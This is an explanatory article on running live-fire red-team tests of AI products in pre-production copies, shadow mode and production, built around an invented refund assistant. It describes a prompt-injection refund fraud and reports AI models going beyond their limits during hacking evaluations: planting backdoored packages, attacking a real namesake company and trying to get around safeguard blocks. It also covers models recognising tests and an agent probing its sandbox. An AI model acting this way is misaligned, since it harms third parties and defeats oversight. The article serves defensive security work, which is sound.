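# Live-fire testing of AI defences in pre-production environments

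## What a live-fire test of AI defences is

In a live-fire test, a team carries out real attacks on running systems while the people who defend those systems try to detect and stop the attacks. The phrase comes from army training with real ammunition. In a test of an AI system, the target is a complete product, such as a customer-service assistant or a coding agent, along with the software around it and the staff who monitor it. A developer can run the test before release on a pre-production copy, a working replica that includes the system's defences and monitoring but serves no real users. Some organisations, including banks, also commission attacks on production, the live system with real users and data.

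The exercise should show whether an attack gets through, and whether anybody notices soon enough to limit the damage.

### The system and its defences

Take an invented example: a retailer's support assistant that reads customer email, searches a document store and can issue refunds of up to $200.

The assistant is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The retailer's developers give the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that covers whom the assistant works for, the refund policy and when to pass a case to a person. The assistant looks up information in a document store, which holds policy pages, product manuals and order notes. Tools are functions that turn the model's text into actions, and this assistant has three, which read the mailbox, search the document store and pay refunds. Guardrails check inputs, outputs or actions and can block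 them. One guardrail here scans incoming email for suspicious instructions, and another checks each refund request before the refund is paid. Logging keeps a record of all this, and engineers call all the records a system emits its telemetry. A rule or a second model checks the telemetry and raises an alert when the recorded activity may be an attack.

Guardrails, logging and alerts exist for defence, and some of the other parts also help. Training may lead the model to refuse some malicious requests, and the system prompt can tell it to ignore orders that appear in email, but both depend on the model's compliance, which the attacker is trying to undermine. A limit in ordinary code is more reliable. The retailer's payment software rejects any refund above $200, whatever the model requests. If the limit were only in the system prompt, a persuasive enough email might get the model to exceed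 it. The document store provides no defence, and attackers can use it as a way in if outsiders can add text to it.

The typical attack on such a system is prompt injection, in which text that the AI system reads as data contains instructions meant to redirect it. Suppose a customer emails to complain about a broken kettle and adds a line of white text at the end, telling the assistant that the kettle has already been returned and that the customer is owed $190. If the trick works once, the attacker sends the same email from twenty accounts and collects $3,800, with every payment under the limit. If someone on the security desk spots the pattern after the third payment and switches off the refund tool, the loss is $570. A test of the email scanner alone would record the same failure in both cases.

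That difference is the main reason to test the whole system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes most AI systems as one or more models inside many layers of traditional software, and points out that parts that are safe separately can be vulnerable in combination. With the right controls, engineers can also build a secure system out of insecure parts. They may have to, because many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them) for over a decade, with little progress on making image classifiers robust. If the model will sometimes fail, security depends heavily on the layers outside it, including the people who form the outermost layer.

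### The teams

The red team carries out the attacks. It may consist of people, AI agents or both. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (Al-Azzawi, Doan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the US standards agency NIST's definition of a red team as "a group of people authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack". The colour comes from military maps, which mark hostile forces in red.

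Al-Azzawi and colleagues also distinguish two uses of "red team". In a cybersecurity exercise, the red team attacks a blue team that is defending its assets. In security testing, the red team is the testers, and there need not be a blue team. When an AI company announces that it has red-teamed a model, it is usually using the term in the second sense.

A live-fire test needs a blue team of staff who watch logs and alerts, investigate and respond. They do triage (deciding whether an alert is a real attack and how urgent it is) and then containment (stopping an attack under way). For the support assistant, the blue team might be one analyst on shift and an engineer authorised to suspend refunds. Ideally, they are the same people who will do the job after release.

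A small control team knows the whole plan, referees the exercise and can stop it. It works from the rules of engagement, a written agreement on what the red team may do. In large military exercises, the control team has its own headquarters. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA, 2025) reported that "Exercise Control" for NATO's Cyber Coalition 2025 exercise was based at a cyber range in Tallinn, while more than 1,300 specialists joined remotely.

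In purple teaming, the red and blue teams work together openly, comparing each attack with what the defenders saw. This is a good way to improve alerts, but it gives less information about whether an analyst would have looked at the right screen during routine work.

### Neighbouring kinds of test

Several other exercises share methods or vocabulary with live-fire testing. They differ mainly in what is running and what the defenders do during the exercise.

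| Exercise | What is running | What the defenders do | What the organiser learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Nothing; participants talk through a scenario | Describe how they would respond | Whether people know their roles and who decides |
| Benchmark | A model or guardrail, on a fixed set of cases | Nothing | How often that component fails on those cases |
| Penetration test | The system or a copy of it | Usually nothing; they may know the schedule | Which weaknesses a skilled attacker can exploit |
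| Model-only red teaming | The model, usually through a chat window | Nothing | What harmful output people can draw from it |
| Live-fire test | The complete system with its monitoring | Detect, investigate and contain | Whether attacks succeed, and whether staff stop them in time |

Live-fire tests are hardest to distinguish from penetration tests, since both use real attacks on running software. A penetration tester who discovers the kettle trick writes it up and looks for the next flaw. The security desk may even have instructions to ignore the tester's traffic. The history of the field in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) lists such technical assessments separately from extended red-team operations, which pursue a set objective and test detection and response along the way. A live-fire test is an extended operation of this kind against an AI product.

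A tabletop exercise can establish that the on-call engineer has authority to suspend refunds, but not that the alert reaches the engineer's phone. Benchmarks measure a component precisely, but only on cases written in advance, while an attacker who fails with one wording tries another. The other exercises are still useful, because a live-fire test is the most laborious of the five. It would be wasteful to run one just to discover that the email scanner misses injections in Spanish, which a benchmark could show in an afternoon.

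In an evaluation of attacking ability, an AI developer or a government institute gives a model a practice network and measures how far the model can break in. Such an evaluation needs much the same isolated environment as a live-fire test, but it measures the model's skill as an attacker, and the network may have no defenders at all. It does not measure how well a product's guardrails or its blue team perform.

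### From war games to AI agents

Majumdar and colleagues trace the red team to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red standing for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA) applied the idea to computers and had independent evaluators play attackers against classified systems.

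The Eligible Receiver 97 exercise revealed how defenders performed against an attack they did not know was coming. In June 1997 an NSA red team posed as hostile foreign hackers and used publicly available tools to break into working US Defense Department networks. The exercise showed that no single body was in charge of responding to the break-ins, which no list of software flaws would have revealed. In 1998 the Pentagon set up a joint task force for network defence.

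Eligible Receiver ran on production networks, but the best-known exercise since then, Locked Shields, uses replicas. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, has held it every year since 2010. SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026) describes it as the world's largest live-fire cyber defence exercise and says it has grown from four nations in the first edition to 41. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) describes 16 teams playing rapid-reaction units sent to help Berylia, a fictitious ally. Over two days, they defend simulated power grids, 5G networks, satellite systems and, new in 2026, an election system against about 8,000 attacks in real time. They also handle press questions, legal problems and government-level decisions while the attacks continue. A software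 company would not attempt anything near this scale for a refund assistant, but it can use the same basic arrangement, in which defenders face real attacks on a replica that nobody depends on and their work is part of the test.

Crossed Swords, also a CCDCOE exercise, trains the attackers. Cowan (2019), in *UGVs join Crossed Swords cyber exercise*, reported that it prepared the specialists who form the red teams at Locked Shields, and that the 2019 edition drew just over 100 participants from 21 countries. It has since expanded into a rehearsal of offensive and defensive operations under military command, and AI became part of it in two steps in quick succession.

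The 2025 exercise had about 240 participants from 40 nations. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), written by the exercise's directors, describes an initial experiment on a single self-hosted server with limited computing power. Participants planned an operation without AI, then with openly available language models that had been given the exercise scenario and NATO planning doctrine. The directors concluded that the models produced in seconds results that would have taken hours, but that an expert still had to check them for errors and gaps. They did not report measuring whether the plans were better.

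A year later, participants used AI for more than planning. The active phase of Crossed Swords 2026 ran from 2 to 6 November, with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries (Teige, 2026, *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill*). *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that participants built and tested AI agents for cyber operations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, with an emphasis on keeping humans in charge. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) adds that the operators deployed their agents during the exercise with OpenAI's help. OpenAI presents Daybreak as a programme for defensive work such as reviewing software and testing fixes, whereas *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes its use in training for offensive operations.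 These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because attackers and defenders do the same work to find a flaw.

Participants used these agents as tools. These accounts don't describe anyone attacking an AI product to test its guardrails and blue team. Crossed Swords 2026 is therefore good evidence that a red team can now use AI agents in an exercise, but it doesn't tell us how AI defences perform in one.

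### Where AI red teaming belongs

AI developers adopted the term "red team" without many of the practices that network defenders had built around it. Sinha and colleagues cite an earlier systematic review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported planning before the engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. The review could count only what researchers write up, and few academics publish their scoping meetings, so the gap in practice is probably narrower.

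One proposal is to treat AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. The main argument for this is that attackers do not care which part of a system is AI. Someone who cannot talk a support assistant into a refund may steal an employee's password and edit the refund policy in the document store. A team that tests only the model will never try that. A conventional cyber red team might, but then rate the edit as minor vandalism because it has not realised that the assistant takes instructions from whatever it reads. Another argument is that the approach saves work. Cyber red teams already have rules of engagement, methods for modelling attackers, procedures for disclosing flaws and libraries of tools, and they have previously extended their work to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

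Opponents hold that AI differs in kind from other software. They want separate disclosure centres and bug-bounty schemes for AI flaws, and they fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not. That seems too strong, since their own paper lists differences, including failures that emerge only in rare situations, behaviour that nobody can explain from the inside, and flaws with no patch. Their precedents are a better answer. Security engineers have dealt for years with Spectre, a class of processor flaws with no general cure, and with an internet routing protocol that is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. They block the attacks they know, make others harder and add layers of defence. The case for a joint team in a live-fire test looks convincing,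 provided the team accepts that an AI system may resist an attack once and fall to the identical attack an hour later. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend randomised tests under varied conditions.

Majumdar and colleagues also object that AI red teaming focuses too much on the model, but their remedy is more about when to test than who does the testing. They regard red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, and they argue that companies miss its purpose when they test only what they have already built. Their framework covers seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, a red team would ask questions that testers treat as settled in a live-fire test: whether the task needs AI at all or, for the retailer, whether a program that reads email from strangers should be able to pay out money.

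They want red teams to check at the design stage that the architecture includes monitoring, which directly affects live-fire testing. If the retailer's developers never set the system up to record which email or document led to each refund, the blue team cannot trace the kettle fraud, and the company learns this a few weeks before launch, when the repair is expensive.

Some attacks begin during model development, before the pre-production copy is made. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that the US government organise exercises in which intelligence-community teams test the security of AI infrastructure and private firms try to poison frontier models during development. If a poisoned training run gave a model a backdoor that activates on a particular phrase, the pre-production copy would have it too. A red team that did not know the phrase could attack the copy for a week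 without triggering the backdoor.

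## Choosing between a pre-production copy and the live system

A pre-production copy inherits any flaw in the model, including a planted backdoor, but it may lack much of what surrounds the model in production. The retailer's copy can have the same assistant, guardrails and alerts as the live product, but it is unlikely to have thousands of genuine customer emails a day, a working connection to a payment company, or an analyst who is also investigating a stolen laptop. However, the red team can break the copy and start again the next day without any customer losing anything.

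Before the first release, the complete product exists only as a pre-production copy, so the retailer mostly has to decide which questions it must answer before launch and which can wait for a test on the live system.

### The case for testing production

Attackers can exploit faults in the live system that a pre-production copy lacks because nobody knew to reproduce them. For example, an engineer may have widened the assistant's access to order records during a busy weekend and forgotten to narrow it again, or refund alerts may go to a mailing list whose only reader left in June. A copy also becomes outdated, so one built in March is weak evidence about a system that engineers have altered every week since. In its August 2026 technical report on an incident in which its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI writes that gaps in production often appear through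 human error, or through several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. It urges organisations to have their own AI agents attack production continuously, to check that key protections still hold.

Production also has the real staff on a normal shift. In the kettle fraud, the loss depends on whether an analyst connects three small refunds while forty other alerts wait in the queue. Precision, the share of alerts that are attacks, depends heavily on the mix of genuine and hostile traffic, so a copy that receives only the red team's emails makes the analyst's job far too easy. The connections to other companies are real too. The payment company's fraud desk might freeze the retailer's account after the tenth refund or do nothing, whereas a dummy payment service does whatever its developers programmed.

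EU law requires some financial firms to test on production systems. Under Article 26 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 regulation, they must carry out "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years, unless their regulator changes the interval. Each test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions and run on the live systems that support them. These are live-fire tests because the firm's defenders take part and are not warned beforehand. The authorities select these firms, which include large banks, payment companies, trading venues and insurers, for their importance and risk.

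The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the procedure and some of the reasoning. A conventional penetration test would not cover the full range of a firm's people, processes and technologies. The blue team must not know about the test, because staff who knew would probably be more alert, which would change the outcome. Secrecy does not strictly require the live system, but a firm would struggle to keep a test on a copy secret, because analysts have no ordinary reason to watch a system without customers.

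A control team manages the test inside the firm. The Commission wants the team to be as small as possible, with members senior enough to reach the management board. The team assesses the risks, chooses the testers, approves the attack plan and receives a progress report at least weekly. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can still test the remaining steps of the attack. If an analyst detects the intrusion, the control team has to stop the response from escalating too far, for instance to a call to the police, and propose a way to continue in secret. The team's leader can suspend the test when data or important services are at risk.

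The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. The European Commission bases this minimum on experience with TIBER-EU, the red-teaming framework of the European Central Bank (ECB). The testers work from at least three scenarios, at most one of which may depart from known threats. When the attacks end, the control team's leader tells the blue team what has happened. Within ten weeks, attackers and defenders must replay their actions together. They must also carry out purple teaming on weaknesses that the test exposed and, where relevant, on matters that the testers could not reach. During the attack phase, the two sides may cooperate openly only as a last resort, if the test would otherwise have to stop. This order lets the firm test its defenders without warning before they learn what the attackers know.

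About a year can pass between the regulator's notice and the replay. That includes preparation, which may take six months, and gathering intelligence on likely attackers, which typically takes another four weeks. A retailer that updates its assistant every month would by then be replaying attacks on a version it no longer runs.

The EU rules are also weaker evidence against copies than they may appear. DORA adds these tests to an ordinary programme that includes yearly testing of the systems behind critical functions. It also requires central securities depositories and central counterparties, which securities trading depends on, to assess vulnerabilities before every deployment of important software. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) lets a firm add pre-production systems to the scope if this does not harm the test of its critical functions. None of these rules is specific to AI. A bank's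 AI assistant would be a target if it supported a critical function, but the red team may enter through any part of the bank's IT, including a chatbot that nobody considered critical.

### The case for the copy

The regulators warn that testing on production can make services stop responding, cause crashes, damage critical systems, and lead to data being lost, altered or disclosed. Their precautions include strict experience requirements for testers and a ban on certain actions, such as deliberately interrupting a critical function. The ban is prudent, but real attackers won't follow it. A copy allows exercises that few companies would permit on the live system. The red team can have the assistant refund every order in the database, replace the whole refund policy, or send one customer's address to another. The blue team then has to restore the document store from a backup under time pressure.

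A copy also makes it practical to repeat attacks, which is necessary because AI systems respond inconsistently. If an injected email works 5% of the time, one attempt will probably miss the flaw, but 60 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of exposing it. Sending 60 near-identical hostile emails to the live system would alert the analysts and might teach them to recognise that one email. An attempt could also change the system for later ones, for example by planting a false refund rule in the document store. On a copy, the control team restores the starting state before each run, and engineers can repeat the same set of attacks after a fix.

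Testing a copy also carries less legal risk. A realistic attack on production may involve collecting employees' passwords, deceiving them by telephone and reading customers' data, and the ECB tells firms to obtain a thorough legal analysis beforehand. The retailer also cannot authorise attacks on somebody else's computers. Under DORA, a financial firm must ensure that any outside provider included in the test takes part. If the test might harm the provider's other customers, the provider can instead arrange a pooled test with several financial firms. That could suit banks that depend on the same supplier of AI models, though it adds parties to an already slow process.

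A copy removes some of these problems only if its builders are careful. If the copy calls a hosted model over the internet, the supplier still receives the malicious prompts and may suspend the account, so the retailer should check its contract. If developers fill the mailbox with real customer email, they put personal data in a system that they have invited people to attack. Invented data avoids this but tends to be too tidy, because genuine complaints include forwarded threads, photographs of receipts and angry demands for money that look a lot like attacks.

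The staff are the copy's main weakness. The control team can reduce this weakness by sending the copy's alerts, unlabelled, to the ordinary security queue, where the usual analyst has to triage them along with everything else. This takes some of the desk's attention away from real attacks, and an analyst who can't find the customer named in an alert may soon guess that it comes from a test.

### When the copy's configuration differs

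A configuration gap is any difference in settings, instructions, permissions or surrounding software that might change the test result. It can make the live system look more or less secure than it is. If the developers turn off the retailer's email scanner in the copy because it keeps deleting their test messages, attacks look easier than they are. If the copy's assistant can search only 50 harmless policy pages while the live one can also search notes that customers have written, tests on the copy miss attacks placed in those notes.

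OpenAI evaluates its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. It runs these evaluations without production safeguards to measure the most that the models can do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested how often models compromised infrastructure outside their task, comparing lightweight research prompts with a production system prompt and harness (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions). In preliminary experiments, the production setup could reduce the propensity to compromise such infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline.

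Suppose a model strayed out of bounds in 30 of 100 runs under the research prompt. A hundredfold drop would bring the rate to about 3 in 1,000, so a team that made 100 runs of the same model in the production configuration would most likely see no violations and report very different findings. The hundredfold drop is therefore good reason to distrust any test that leaves out the production harness and prompt.

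OpenAI's experiment does not show how far another organisation's copy is from production. OpenAI wrote that the rate "can drop" by this much, which leaves the typical drop unclear, and did not say how many runs the figure came from. It described the harness as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of Codex, its coding tool, in another. The prompt and the harness changed together, so nobody can tell which mattered. Above all, the experiment measured whether a model exceeds its limits on its own during authorised hacking. The retailer needs to know whether an outsider can make its assistant misbehave, and whether the blue team notices. A system prompt that keeps a model within its limits might do little against a well-written injection.

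There is also no standard correction for results from a mismatched copy. In a September 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models reached real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic checked recorded actions against a safeguard in the auto mode of its coding product, Claude Code. The safeguard reviews each proposed action and can deny it. It would have denied 66% of one model's actions, 55% of another's and 7% of a third's. Anthropic suspects the third model's rate was low because the activity looked too much like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the safeguard had instructions to allow. These tests also measured attacking ability rather than a defended product, but they make it doubtful that a missing layer has one fixed effect.

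Checking a safeguard against old records also doesn't show how the model would respond to being blocked. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with the safeguard switched on, the model often tried to get around the blocks. The safest course is to include every production layer in the copy, record any remaining differences, and judge before the test how each is likely to bias the result.

### Models that recognise a test

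Secrecy can keep the analysts from behaving unusually, but it is harder to hide a test from a model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of models in evaluations from 333 records of real use. The answers were scored by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors. Needham and colleagues (2025), whose method *EvalDetectBench* extended, had reported scores of up to 0.95 on records of agents using tools, as the support assistant does.

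Those models were answering a direct question, but there is some evidence that models internally distinguish tests from real use even when nobody asks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real-use prompts from the internal activity of each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7.

Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less settled. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting findings. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which shows that the problem is possible but not that it is common. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues found that stating that they are under test has little effect on what reasoning models do. However, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model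 because it appeared to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, may explain part of the disagreement. It treats test awareness as several separate abilities and warns that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which ability was measured.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model may behave worse under test than in real use, the opposite of the usual worry. The company gave its models a hacking exercise on a simulated internet that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a backdoored software package, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. In every harmful run, the model appeared to believe, correctly, that at least part of the situation was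 fake.

Those rates probably overstate what would happen elsewhere, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. It is also unclear whether the belief caused the behaviour or was only an excuse for it. When Anthropic replayed the original Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Still, a team that sees an assistant obey a malicious email in a pre-production copy cannot assume it would have obeyed in production.

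Signs of permission may affect a model's behaviour more than signs of realism. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When Anthropic replayed key moments, the model acted against the company's site in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business barely changed the rate, which fell to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The model was acting as an attacker, so these figures do not transfer to a refund assistant. They are still a reason to remove messages such as "sandbox: all actions allowed" from a copy unless production has them too.

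A team can also adapt Li and colleagues' method to check how easily the model recognises the copy as a test. The team would collect the same assistant's records from the copy and from real use, remove the labels, and ask the model which are tests. Both sets should come from the same model, because Li and colleagues found that which model produced a real-use record explained about 11% of the variation in scores. A result near 0.5, which is chance, would be reassuring but not proof, since the model might notice more during a task than when reading a transcript. Moving the exercise to production would not fully solve the problem, because a clumsy attack can look like a test there too.

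### Shadow mode and limited release

Shadow mode is one of the useful steps between a copy and full release. The new system receives real inputs, but the surrounding software blocks its side effects. The retailer's staff keep answering customer email, while a duplicate of each message goes to the assistant. The assistant searches the document store, drafts a reply and requests a refund. The software records the draft and the request but doesn't send the reply or pay the refund.

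Testing on the live system gives the blue team a normal day's email, which a copy struggles to provide. The team can count how many alerts genuine customers cause before anyone has to rely on the alerts. The red team can also send attacks to the public address and see whether an analyst finds them among the complaints. The control team has to plan for the human staff, who will also receive the attack emails and could fall for them.

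Blocking side effects is hard because an action that looks like reading can send information out. If the assistant opens a link in an email, the web address may carry a customer's order number to the attacker's server. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. Microsoft has since patched it. A shadow system that reads real mail needs protection against such leaks from the first day.

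In shadow mode, the customer also sees and answers only the human's reply, so an attacker who builds up trust over five messages can't react to what the assistant wrote. Qi and colleagues note that a small error early in an agent's work can grow into a high-impact action several steps later. Once the software blocks the first action, the team can only guess what those later steps would have been.

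A limited release lets the conversation continue. The retailer allows the assistant to take real actions on a small share of email, perhaps 1%, and caps refunds at $20 each and $500 a day in total. If the payment software enforces the daily cap, refund fraud costs at most $500 a day. The cap doesn't stop the assistant from leaking addresses. That risk needs a separate limit, such as giving the assistant access only to the orders of the customer who wrote in.

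A month of limited release without incident is weak evidence of security. If software routes 1% of email at random to the assistant and a fraudster writes from twenty accounts, the chance that at least one message reaches it is about 18%. The control team can instead route the red team's accounts to the assistant deliberately. The team is then running a test on a production system that real customers are also using, and it needs the same risk assessment and power to stop the test as a bank would.

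The table matches the retailer's questions to the environment most likely to answer them.

| Test question | Best environment | Main reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| How often does an injected email obtain a refund? | Copy with production settings | Needs many runs from the same starting state |
| How bad is the damage if every guardrail fails? | Copy | Too destructive for the live system |
| Does a fix stop the attack? | Copy | Engineers can repeat the identical attacks |
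| Does the fix block genuine customers? | Shadow mode | Needs real email; nobody has to suffer the mistakes |
| How many false alerts will a normal day bring? | Shadow mode | A copy rarely has a realistic mix of traffic |
| Can an attacker win the assistant over across several messages? | Copy, then limited release | Shadow mode cuts off the exchange |
| Does the assistant behave differently under test? | Copy and limited release, compared | No single environment can show a difference |
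| Does the payment company react to the fraud? | Production or limited release | Needs the company's agreement |
| Does an unwarned analyst notice and act in time? | Production | Unlabelled alerts from a copy are an approximation |
| Has a recent change opened a gap? | Production, repeatedly | A copy may predate the change |

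## Building the copy and isolating it

The assistant and its defences should behave in the retailer's copy as they will in production, but nothing the red team does may reach a customer, a bank or anybody else's computer. The builders therefore match production in whatever affects an attack or its detection, replace whatever connects to the outside world, and isolate the copy. Before the first launch, they match the configuration that the retailer has approved for release.

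### What has to match

Suppliers often offer a hosted model under a general name and later point that name at a newer version. The copy should therefore use the exact version planned for release, with the same settings for randomness and response length. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for testing advanced models. *Sandboxing*, part of Inspect's documentation, points out that a software image's label can likewise refer to a different image after the publisher releases an update. Builders can pin the image by its digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents, and change the image only when production changes.

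The copy's system prompt has to match the production prompt word for word, including anything that software inserts at run time, such as the date or the customer's name. The tools need the same permissions and the same descriptions, which the model reads. Developers tend to give a test system a single database account with full access because it is easier to set up. An injected email that asks for another customer's address might then succeed in the copy but fail in production.

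Guardrail thresholds can easily differ between the copy and production because developers adjust them often. Suppose the email scanner gives each message a score from 0 to 1 and production blocks anything above 0.8. If the copy still has a threshold of 0.6 from an earlier experiment, it will block an attack scoring 0.7 that production would let through.

The document store should be about as large as the real one, with the same search software and the same rules on who can add text. The assistant reads only the few passages that best match a question, so a false refund rule is more likely to reach it from a store of 50 pages than from one of 5,000. If the assistant has a memory (notes it keeps between conversations), the copy needs one too, because an attacker may plant an instruction in one conversation that takes effect in the next.

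Differences in the log pipeline can distort the blue team's results without affecting the attack. If production forwards its logs every five minutes and the copy forwards them immediately, an attacker who sends the kettle email once a minute could collect five refunds, or $950, before a production analyst saw any of them. In the copy, the analyst would see the first refund right away. Alert rules that compare activity with a normal level are a problem even when the builders copy them exactly. A rule that fires when refunds reach twice their usual hourly number will fire on almost any refund in a copy that usually pays none, so the control team should generate ordinary refunds in the background.

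A script can export the configurations of the production system and the copy and list the differences, which is more reliable than asking developers what they changed. But matching files don't prove that the running software uses them, so testers should also send one email that scores just below the scanner's threshold and one that scores just above it.

### Substitutes and the errors they introduce

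Invented customer data has to be consistent. If an order number in the mailbox matches nothing in the order database, the assistant will refuse the refund for a reason unrelated to security. Some guardrails also depend on details of the data. A filter that looks for card numbers in outgoing messages may check the last digit, which card issuers calculate from the others. Such a filter will miss a made-up number with the wrong last digit, and the test will record a leak that the filter would have blocked in production.

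The copy needs new credentials with the same rights as the production ones. The builders should also search the copied settings, documents and old logs for real passwords and keys, because a red team that finds one can enter production without breaking through any barrier.

For email, the retailer can run an internal mail server that accepts every outgoing message but delivers none outside the copy. This setup lacks the real mail provider's spam filter and sender checks, so the assistant may receive attacks that would never reach it in production. If the provider agrees, the red team can first send each attack email through it to a spare mailbox to see which ones arrive and whether the white text survives.

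For refunds, the copy should include the retailer's own payment software, which enforces the $200 limit, and replace only the payment company with a dummy. A dummy that approves every refund immediately will exaggerate the losses if the real company holds repeated refunds to one card. It will also hide faults that appear only when payment is slow, such as an assistant that repeats a refund request after thirty seconds without an answer. The builders can program delays and refusals from the real company's documentation, but they will miss any behaviour the documentation leaves out.

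Simulating other outside services, such as parcel tracking, involves a choice between consistent replies and the range of requests the simulation can handle. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how government bodies from several countries jointly tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The tools only simulated their actions, which made the tests somewhat less realistic but avoided unexpected effects in the real world. In some of the public test sets that the group adapted, a language model had improvised each tool's replies. This was flexible, but the same request could get different replies, so the group wrote those tools by hand. However, a hand-written tracking service can answer only the questions its author foresaw. The retailer could let a model draft the replies, then save them and reuse them in every attack run.

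Even an invented name can match a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real namesake of its fictional target. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability for AI developers, recommends repeating the name check before each run because people constantly register new domains. The retailer can instead use domains that it owns. It can also use the ending ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it, but a mailbox full of customers with ".example" addresses is an obvious sign of a test.

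*What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and asked it to work out how and why it had got there. The agent found AISI's name in network settings and security certificates, and inferred an employee's full name from a username in the sandbox's settings. When AISI hid these clues, the agent repeatedly found other routes to the same information. Stripping out all detail may not help, because an empty environment also suggests a test. The retailer's assistant can't inspect certificates with its three tools, so the clues to fix first are the ones it can see, such as a mailbox that holds only twelve messages or a thousand customers who all placed their orders on the same afternoon.

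### Isolation in layers

The retailer needs barriers against two dangers. A successful attack may make the assistant send data or money to the wrong place. The red team's AI agents, if it uses any, can run code and may look for routes that nobody intended. Most published guidance comes from organisations that test how well models can attack, so it deals mainly with the second danger.

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three axes: tooling (which tools a model has and whether it can run code), host (whether it could escape to the machine underneath) and network (which other systems it can reach). AISI wants teams to choose the level of isolation on each axis to suit the evaluation. The retailer's assistant has three narrow tools and cannot run code, so the network axis matters most. A red-team agent with a command line needs strict limits on all three.

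The safest starting point for the network is to block all outbound traffic and permit only named exceptions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, documents a working example in *Sandbox Network Isolation*. It runs its tests on a system called Hawk, where by default a sandbox can reach only the other machines in its own run and a server that looks up their names.

Such defaults can be lost without warning. Inspect generates a configuration that gives the sandbox no network access. If a builder writes a custom one, perhaps to add a machine for the dummy payment company, it completely replaces the generated one. Docker Compose, the underlying software, then allows outbound internet access unless the new file turns it off.

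Cutting off the internet can make a test less realistic, because real attackers use it. Irregular argues that some scenarios need controlled access to be realistic, although Semafor reported that the company has since cut off access entirely for the models it tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) announces a compromise, in which teams must justify internet access for each evaluation and more precise controls limit what agents can reach. The retailer's decision is easier because its attacks arrive by email, and if one needs a website to receive stolen data, the control team can host it inside the copy.

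**Accounts and keys.** The copy should have its own cloud account with no rights in the production account. Many cloud machines can fetch credentials from a fixed internal address. METR blocks that address for every sandbox on its main platform.

In both Inspect and Hawk, the program that calls the model runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in, so the agent never holds the model's key. In a live-fire test, however, the program that calls the assistant's model is part of the product and therefore a fair target. To keep the key for the hosted model out of the copy, the retailer can put a small relay outside it that adds the key to each request, much as METR's proxy adds credentials for other services. The relay should accept only the kind of request that the assistant makes. During AISI's experiment, a single call returned the names of more than a thousand customised models, and OpenClaw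 used them to reconstruct a history of AISI's research.

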